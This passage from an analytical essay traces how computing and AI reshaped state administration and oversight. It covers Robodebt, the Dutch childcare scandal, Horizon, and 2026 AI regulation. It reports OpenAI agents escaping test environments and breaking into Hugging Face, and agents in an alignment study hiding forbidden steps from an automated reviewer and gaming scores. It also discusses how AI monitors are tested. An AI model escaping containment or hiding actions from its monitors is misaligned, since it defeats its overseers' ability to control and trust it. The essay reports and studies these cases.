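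The practical half of this argument is strong. A machine can take over a task only after someone has reduced it to fixed steps, and British clerks had worked by fixed steps for decades. The claim that the civil service shaped the idea of the computer itself is harder to establish. Alan Turing based his theoretical machine of 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and paper, but people also calculated that way in observatories and insurance companies.

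### Whether computers changed the state or preserved it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that computers had prevented change. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976, quoted in Stalder 1999), he wrote that the growth and complexity of the postwar decades could have led to political innovation, but the computer arrived "just in time" to save institutions that would otherwise have had to change radically or totter. *Computer power conserves power* (2021) explains that computers let central organisations process everything themselves, so they did not have to delegate decisions to smaller units with more local knowledge. Without computers, Weizenbaum suggested, neighbourhoods might have run welfare, or a government overwhelmed by paperwork might have replaced much of it with a simple payment to everyone on a low income.

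Weizenbaum's claim that computers preserved government structures that might otherwise have been decentralized is hard to test, because nobody can observe the postwar state without computers. One American reform supports only half of it. In 1972 Congress decided to transfer responsibility for welfare for poor people who were old, blind or disabled to the Social Security Administration, which already had a national computer system. More than a thousand state and local offices had run it before. The change took effect in 1974, and early errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As Weizenbaum would have expected, the computer helped a central agency take on work that local offices might have kept. But the old structure did not survive intact, because the local offices lost the power to make these decisions.

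Kenneth Kraemer and John King, of the University of California, Irvine, belonged to a group that studied computing in American city governments in the 1970s, with fieldwork in about forty cities. The group found that computers mostly strengthened whoever was already in charge. Senior officials chose which systems to buy, so the systems tended to produce information that suited them. Mayors benefited in cities they dominated, as did professional managers in cities they ran. In 2006 Kraemer and King looked back over four decades and concluded that information technology had never been an instrument of administrative reform.

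Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and two colleagues disagreed in *Digital Era Governance*, also published in 2006. Since the 1980s many governments had split departments into separate agencies and contracted out their work. Dunleavy's group argued that this movement had ended and that digital technology was now central to its successor, which they called digital-era governance. Governments would reunite fragmented services, organise them around people's needs, and deal with citizens mainly online, until an agency in effect became its website. The group did not claim that technology would do this by itself. They compared seven countries and found that government computing tended to go worse where a few large contractors dominated it, as in Britain.

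The California group studied who gained influence inside city halls that used mainframes, while Dunleavy's group looked at how whole governments organised their services in the early years of the web. A government can reorganise all its services without changing who is in charge. Dunleavy's findings on contractors are better evidence of a transformation, because a department that can't change its own software without a supplier has come to depend on that supplier, whoever runs the department.

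### From the street to the system

Studies of single agencies show who lost the power to make decisions and who gained it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with citizens in person and has real discretion over what they get. Lipsky argued that such officials make policy as well as carry it out, because no legislature can foresee every case.

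Bovens and Zouridis followed Dutch student grants through three stages:

| Stage | What the computer did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Street level, until the mid-1960s | Nothing | Judged each student's talent and need, and set the grant |
| Screen level, by the 1980s | Proposed decisions, and from 1986 made them | Approved the proposals, and later typed in forms |
| System level, developing from about 1996 | Took in applications, decided them and issued the results | Designed and maintained the system, answered questions and heard objections |

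When officials used their own discretion to award student aid, they were often unfair. They sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Decisions made by software do not depend on such details. But the officials also knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on.

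Each stage led to the next. Printing decisions by computer requires standard categories of decision, which in turn require standard information about each student. By the time Parliament wrote the detailed assessment rules into law in 1986, officials were already mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposed decisions. Bovens and Zouridis found no open debate at any point about whether this was desirable.

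Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch speeding case could pass from a police officer to a prosecutor to a judge, each of whom could consider the circumstances. A new law then moved most offences from criminal to administrative law and set fixed fines, which a central agency sent out by computer. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

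Discretion then passed to the people who translated the law into software. They had to define vague terms and choose which databases to link. In the student grants system, for instance, the designers turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula that applied to everyone until a court rejected it. An official who misread those rules would have affected only the students whose files he handled. This was a transformation because the important decisions were now made by different people, few of whom ever met a student.

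Automation could also improve decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research which found that legal quality rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred because officials relied too heavily on software that covered only part of the law. In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles and found that using technology to replace or steer officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

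Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that handle routine cases under "if this, then that" rules, a limit that language models may now loosen. They expected rigidity to be the main danger and proposed three safeguards: legislators would review software as they review laws, the public would have access to the decision rules, and hardship clauses would let officials depart from the rules when the result was plainly unjust.

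### Robodebt

In Australia, the government put the wrong rule into such a system. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme Australians called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided the yearly pay recorded by the tax office evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with the income people had reported. Where the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared earnings, and the person had to prove otherwise.

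Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and earns nothing. The yearly total of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that, under simplified benefit rules, the full payment is $600 a fortnight, and a person can earn $150 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
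|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Debt | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the invented debt is $5,525, though the person reported everything correctly. The same averages would entitle the person to $175 for each fortnight of work, but the person got no credit for this because they had not claimed benefit then. If an employer had given the dates of the job, the system could spread the pay over that period only. That would avoid the error in this example, but it would not help a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

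Such workers were typical. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. He found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid $112 million to settle a class action. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement, which Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* breaks down as $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up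 to $60 million for administration. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Some of those pursued went without food, and bereaved relatives told the court of suicides.

Finding the flaw required no computer expertise. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the royal commission's finding that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The ministers therefore approved the plan without learning of its main defect. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded that it was operating consistently with the law. The anti-corruption commission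 found that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had submitted the proposal as minister and later became prime minister.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Only an appeal would have made the case public. The tribunal rejected averaging in 424 cases, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read Carney's ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The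 New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). At that rate, 424 cases would be about one in ninety of the tribunal's decisions over three years. Someone reading the decisions one by one could miss the pattern, but an agency able to match millions of tax records could have counted the cases it lost.

The government ended the practice in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021 and declared the debts invalid where officials' only evidence of a steady income was averaged tax data. He saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The later findings suggest that it was a mistake and that at least two officials helped to hide it.

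Officials had sometimes used averaging by hand before the automated scheme. Before 2015, however, an officer usually examined a discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. The department investigated about 20,000 cases a year this way, and by late 2016 it was sending about that many notices a week. Automation let the department accuse people with little work, but each person still had to spend time finding old payslips.

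### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and from the mid-2000s the tax office pursued many of them for supposed fraud. It often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small fault. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards costs of €12,000, but had proof of paying only €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. If the allowance were reduced in proportion to the proven costs, the family would owe €250, but the tax office could demand all €10,000.

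From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The software mainly helped staff find cases to investigate, and officials then interpreted the law harshly. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

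For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the law required full repayment, and lower courts followed it. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax office could reclaim a proportionate amount instead, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. The court later examined its own record and apologised. The National Ombudsman had criticised the office's treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but could only make recommendations. Ministers also had reason to be strict, because Parliament had demanded action after Bulgarian fraudsters embarrassed the government in 2013.

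The affair involved many of the problems that Bovens and Zouridis feared in 2002, including the lack of a general hardship clause, which Parliament added only in 2020. But a tax office with paper files could also have reclaimed whole allowances. The clearest effect of using computers was that foreigners came under suspicion without any official having to explain why.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

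In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon in its thousands of branches. Horizon was an accounting system built by ICL, a Fujitsu-owned company. Subpostmasters ran most branches as self-employed contractors and generally had to repay any loss caused by their own carelessness or error. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually treated it as a real loss.

Some shortfalls came from faults in the Horizon software. In one branch in 2015, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed a total of £32,000, so the branch appeared to have lost £24,000 that it had never received.

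Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. People made the decisions to prosecute and convict, but they relied heavily on Horizon's figures. Until 2000, English law required the side that relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule because it was awkward to apply, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the detailed records. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a trial for theft.

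Each court also saw one defendant at a time, and the Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else had the same problem. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. In the month of that report, a barrister warned the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The public did not learn of this advice until years later. Ministers mostly accepted the Post Office's assurances. In 2010 the minister responsible at first declined to meet Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, because the government left the Post Office's operations to its managers.

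The subpostmasters succeeded only by suing together. More than 500 joined a case in which the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused false shortfalls. Appeals then went slowly, so in May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress.

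### The authorities that computers produced

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970. It had recently set up a computing centre to hold records for the state and its towns. The law created a commissioner, independent of the ministries, to check how public bodies used personal data.

Hesse's legislators also worried that a government able to search all its records at once would know much more than the parliament meant to control it. Their law, passed half a century before the current debate about AI, therefore gave the state parliament a right to information from the computer systems and required the commissioner to monitor whether automation shifted power between the branches of government.

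In 1973 Sweden required a licence from a new Data Inspection Board for any computer register of people. Registers multiplied, and in the 1980s Sweden limited the requirement to the more sensitive ones. In 1978, after the newspaper *Le Monde* exposed a plan to link government files through a single identity number, France passed a law creating a data protection authority. The law also barred officials from basing any decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile.

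The United States had more computers than any of these countries but did not create a permanent, independent privacy authority. A 1974 Senate bill proposed a federal privacy board, but the final Privacy Act left agencies largely to police themselves and set up only a temporary study commission. Computers gave many governments a reason to control the use of personal data, but governments could do this without a separate authority. In the European Union, a 1995 directive later required every member state to have an independent supervisor, and since 2018 these authorities have been able to impose large fines.

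Data protection authorities were useful but late in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2020 the Dutch authority found that the tax office's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory, and the next year it fined the office €2.75 million. By then journalists and members of parliament had exposed much of the scandal.

Data protection also covers only part of the problem. Many of the tax records behind Robodebt were accurate, but the department drew the wrong conclusions from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a legal framework for automation in government services, under which agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical faults. Since 2018, European law has given people the right not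 to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, though national legislation can allow exceptions. That right would have been little help to the subpostmasters, because people made the decisions to prosecute and convict them.

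## AI in the bodies that oversee AI

The state of Hesse created its data protection commissioner about twenty years after governments began buying electronic computers. Overseers of advanced AI arrived sooner. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. No statute lets them demand a model, so they see only what developers agree to show them. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. Both bodies let governments learn more about AI, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

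### The European Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. By the four marks, this changed the Commission's legal powers and, at least on paper, who decides whether a model is safe enough to offer in Europe. Developers had largely judged that for themselves.

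So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A misleading answer can lead to a fine, and the Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

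On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about models that had escaped from test environments. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that her officials still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and that Virkkunen thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

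The Interstate Commerce Commission had a similar problem in the 1890s, when it could ask railroads for reports but could not compare the reports. The European Commission has much stronger powers but does not yet know enough to use them fully.

The AI Act also contains outright bans. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

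### The White House Accord and older American laws

The United States has relied mostly on promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as one page long. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results.

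Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies and the White House did agree on dates. Each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then. The Accord has therefore not transformed anything yet. Illinois has put audits into state law, which gives them legal force that the Accord lacks.

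Laws older than the AI industry have had more effect on the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies under its existing powers, and Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim.

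The FTC's members lost their protection from dismissal in June 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up in October, so he both investigates AI companies and helps shape White House policy towards them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three others a month later. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research, another evaluator, at OpenAI differ considerably:

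| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What the company can withhold | Narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
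| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the Anthropic terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes OpenAI's limits on information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes its rules on conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

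In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet the September promise. He thinks the work of one assessor, Goodfire, looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The other two assessors have clearer public roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests.

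Anthropic has its own conflict of interest. It also hired the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away, while no American federal law requires AI companies to keep their evaluators. What outsiders know about Anthropic has begun to change, but without such a law it is too early to call the change lasting. OpenAI's arrangement is still a pilot with a fixed end.

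### AI that drafts rules and summarises cases

The best-documented government uses of AI in rule-making and casework come from bodies that oversee something other than AI. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described an AI tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, to find federal regulations that the government could repeal. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in less than two weeks. A department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times.

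In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Federal rules still need an official's approval and usually a period of public comment, so the department's legal powers haven't changed. But the model's output could in practice determine the rules if officials approve drafts they have no time to check, much as the work of Dutch grant officials was reduced to pressing a button. A plan and one unpublished draft are not enough evidence that this has happened.

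In 2025 Britain's Home Office published the results of a trial of an AI tool that summarised interviews with asylum seekers. The tool saved officials about 23 minutes a case. About 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. Officials still decided every claim, but a caseworker who read only the summary would not know about details it left out. A missing detail about torture or threats could change the outcome.

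### Models that measure AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development its Claude models do. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

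Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude misjudges how much help its users gave it, an AI evaluator may well make the same mistake, just as a reference device would approve a faulty speed camera if both had the same faulty chip.

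An outsider could test this cheaply by having people rate a random sample of 400 tasks. If every task counted equally, this would estimate the true share to within about four percentage points. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, but those claims came from a February report and did not include the new index.

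The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) have a similar weakness. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which could make the success rate look higher or lower than it was.

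Regulators have little to go on besides what companies disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Models that correct and monitor other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that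 it achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale ending at 1 would have a share of 0.5. The experimenters combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others.

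The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

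The agents sometimes cheated. The experimenters monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4 per cent, or about 38. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had hidden forbidden steps from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The hidden benchmark was a more independent check, because the operating system kept the agents from reaching it even if the reviewer missed something. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the team published its code, so others can repeat the work. The study shows that AI can do part of safety research, though people still chose the benchmarks, and it does not show that any institution has handed that work over.

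Automated monitoring of AI agents is already in daily use. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time worked on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checked each of their actions before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

That is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, but the count alone is little evidence of how well the monitor works. The monitor would block 21,000 decisions if it caught 70 per cent of 30,000 dangerous ones, or only 7 per cent of 300,000. To tell these cases apart, someone has to plant known bad actions and count how many get through. METR recently ran a stress test of this general kind on OpenAI's monitors.

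A second system at Anthropic reviews transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, so people examine about one in every one to two million. This changes who decides within the company, since software now settles nearly every case and people mostly see what it selects. But no inspector could read 50 million transcripts a week, so without automated review there would probably be much less review or far fewer agents.

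Outside overseers have the same difficulty. METR and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Britain's AI Security Institute also uses AI in its tests. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, can use one model to grade another's answers.

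### Secrecy by company rule

Developers restrict access to abilities they consider dangerous, much as governments restrict nuclear information. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its own safety framework, and required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

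The Restricted Data statute binds anyone who has the information, whereas OpenAI's restriction applies only to its own model. The company can lift that restriction without asking anyone, and if a competitor trains a model with the same abilities, OpenAI cannot stop the release. A person who breaks the company's rules may lose a job or an account, while someone who communicates Restricted Data may go to prison.

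Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because releasing it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. An outsider often cannot tell which reason applies, just as ranchers in Utah could not tell whether the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about fallout protected the country or the commission itself.

Embedded evaluators have the right to say publicly that a company is limiting what they can publish. METR can say that Anthropic's redactions are excessive, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

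## Whether AI differs in degree or in kind

If AI changes the bodies meant to oversee it, it does what the railroad, the telegraph, the bomb and the computer did before it. AI may still differ from them in degree, with the same effects arriving faster or on a larger scale. It would differ in kind if it removed a step or a check on which every earlier case relied. The argument for a difference in kind has five premises:

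1. Earlier technologies left the judgement of cases to people.
2. Governments needed many people's cooperation, and those people could refuse.
3. Governments had time to rebuild their institutions.
4. Overseers had tools that were separate from the thing they oversaw.
5. Earlier machines did not act outside their instructions.

Earlier cases contradict all five to some extent, so the argument depends on what is left of each premise once the exceptions come out.

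### Software that already decided cases

Computers were deciding individual cases long before anyone had a language model, as the Dutch student grants system and Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

In earlier automated systems, people made a judgement when they wrote the rule, and anyone who objected could challenge it. A Dutch court could reject the formula for travel expenses, and an Australian tribunal member could rule that averaging a year's pay had no legal basis. A language model can decide cases for which nobody has written a rule. Suppose a law lets an agency waive a penalty if a late payment was "excusable". In 1996, programmers would have had to list the acceptable excuses in advance, such as a stay in hospital. A model can read a letter from a mother whose former husband hid her post and grant the waiver, even though no list mentions such a case. But if it refuses the next parent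 with a similar letter, a court may find no rule to strike down. The model can write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it reached the result.

Unexplained decisions are not new either, since juries give no reasons. But each jury decides only one case, while a model that misreads a certain kind of letter will misread it in every office that uses the model. AI adds the ability to make unexplained decisions at the scale of a computer system. An agency could avoid much of this problem by making the model apply only written rules, but it would lose the flexibility that made the model attractive.

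### Governing with fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government's need for people acts as a check on it. In their view, people steer economies and states openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems cannot run without them. A government that antagonises its soldiers risks a coup, and one that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came with it, and politicians have less to fear from ignoring voters. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by machines. The closest precedent is the oil state, which needs little tax from its citizens and tends to listen to them less.

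Nuclear weapons had already reduced the number of people a government needs for one enormous act. Suppose each officer in the five two-person crews that control an American missile squadron independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing the order. A crew obeys only if both officers do, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that at least two crews obey, which is enough to launch every missile, is

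1 − 0.36⁵ − 5 × 0.64 × 0.36⁴ ≈ 0.94

Even if each officer had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the launch would go ahead 37 per cent of the time. An occupying army would lose half its strength if half its soldiers refused.

Governments could therefore use great force with very little cooperation long before AI. But the bomb weakened the check only on the decision to use it. Governments still needed taxpayers, police officers and judges, and tens of thousands of workers to build the weapons. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments ceasing to depend on people in taxation, policing and the courts together, which has no good precedent.

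AI may also make refusals less independent of one another. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack. A different officer in his place might have reported one. A thousand copies of the same model will mostly obey or refuse an order together, so whoever trains the model largely decides for all of them. A developer could train its models to refuse unlawful orders, and they might do so more reliably than soldiers, but this check would depend on one developer rather than on the consciences of many people.

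The need for human cooperation was never a very strict check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states revoked rights and ideologies drove people to genocide even when every system ran on human labour. Their forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies across accounts of gradual disempowerment. If AI never becomes good enough to replace police officers, for example, they can still refuse orders.

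*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor, where state and society are both strong and restrain each other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 outside the corridor because the state came to dominate, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had a persistently weak state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) could push a free country out of the corridor by making its state too strong or too weak. Officials could use it to watch and control citizens much more closely. Or companies and private groups could gain new abilities faster than the state, which would then struggle to govern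 them or to keep its legitimacy.

The telegraph in India gave British officials faster control and later helped Indians organise against them, so it had a little of both effects. The corridor argument is therefore mainly about degree. But it does complicate the obvious remedy of keeping AI out of government, which might protect citizens from an overbearing state but might also leave that state unable to regulate the companies that use AI.

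### The time to correct a mistake

Governments have sometimes reacted to a new technology very quickly. President Truman took control of the atom bomb the day after Nagasaki, and Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission within a year. They took much longer to correct what they had set up:

| First arrangement | Correction | Years between | The technology meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspectors paid by owners, 1838 | Board of salaried inspectors, 1852 | 14 | Boilers were becoming safer |
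| Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 | Power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 19 | Trains changed little after 1897 |
| Radio licences open to any qualified applicant, 1912 | Federal Radio Commission, 1927 | 15 | Broadcasting began |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Separate safety regulator, 1974 | 28 | Private power reactors arrived and grew much larger |
| Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 27 | The enrichment methods that inspectors missed were already old |
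| Voluntary testing at Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | European power to enforce rules on AI models, 2026 | 3 | From February to August 2026 alone, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its own models led rose from under 1 to 26 per cent |

The last row compares two different governments, and nobody yet knows whether the European rules will also need correcting. Anthropic estimated its figure itself, and a share of work can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

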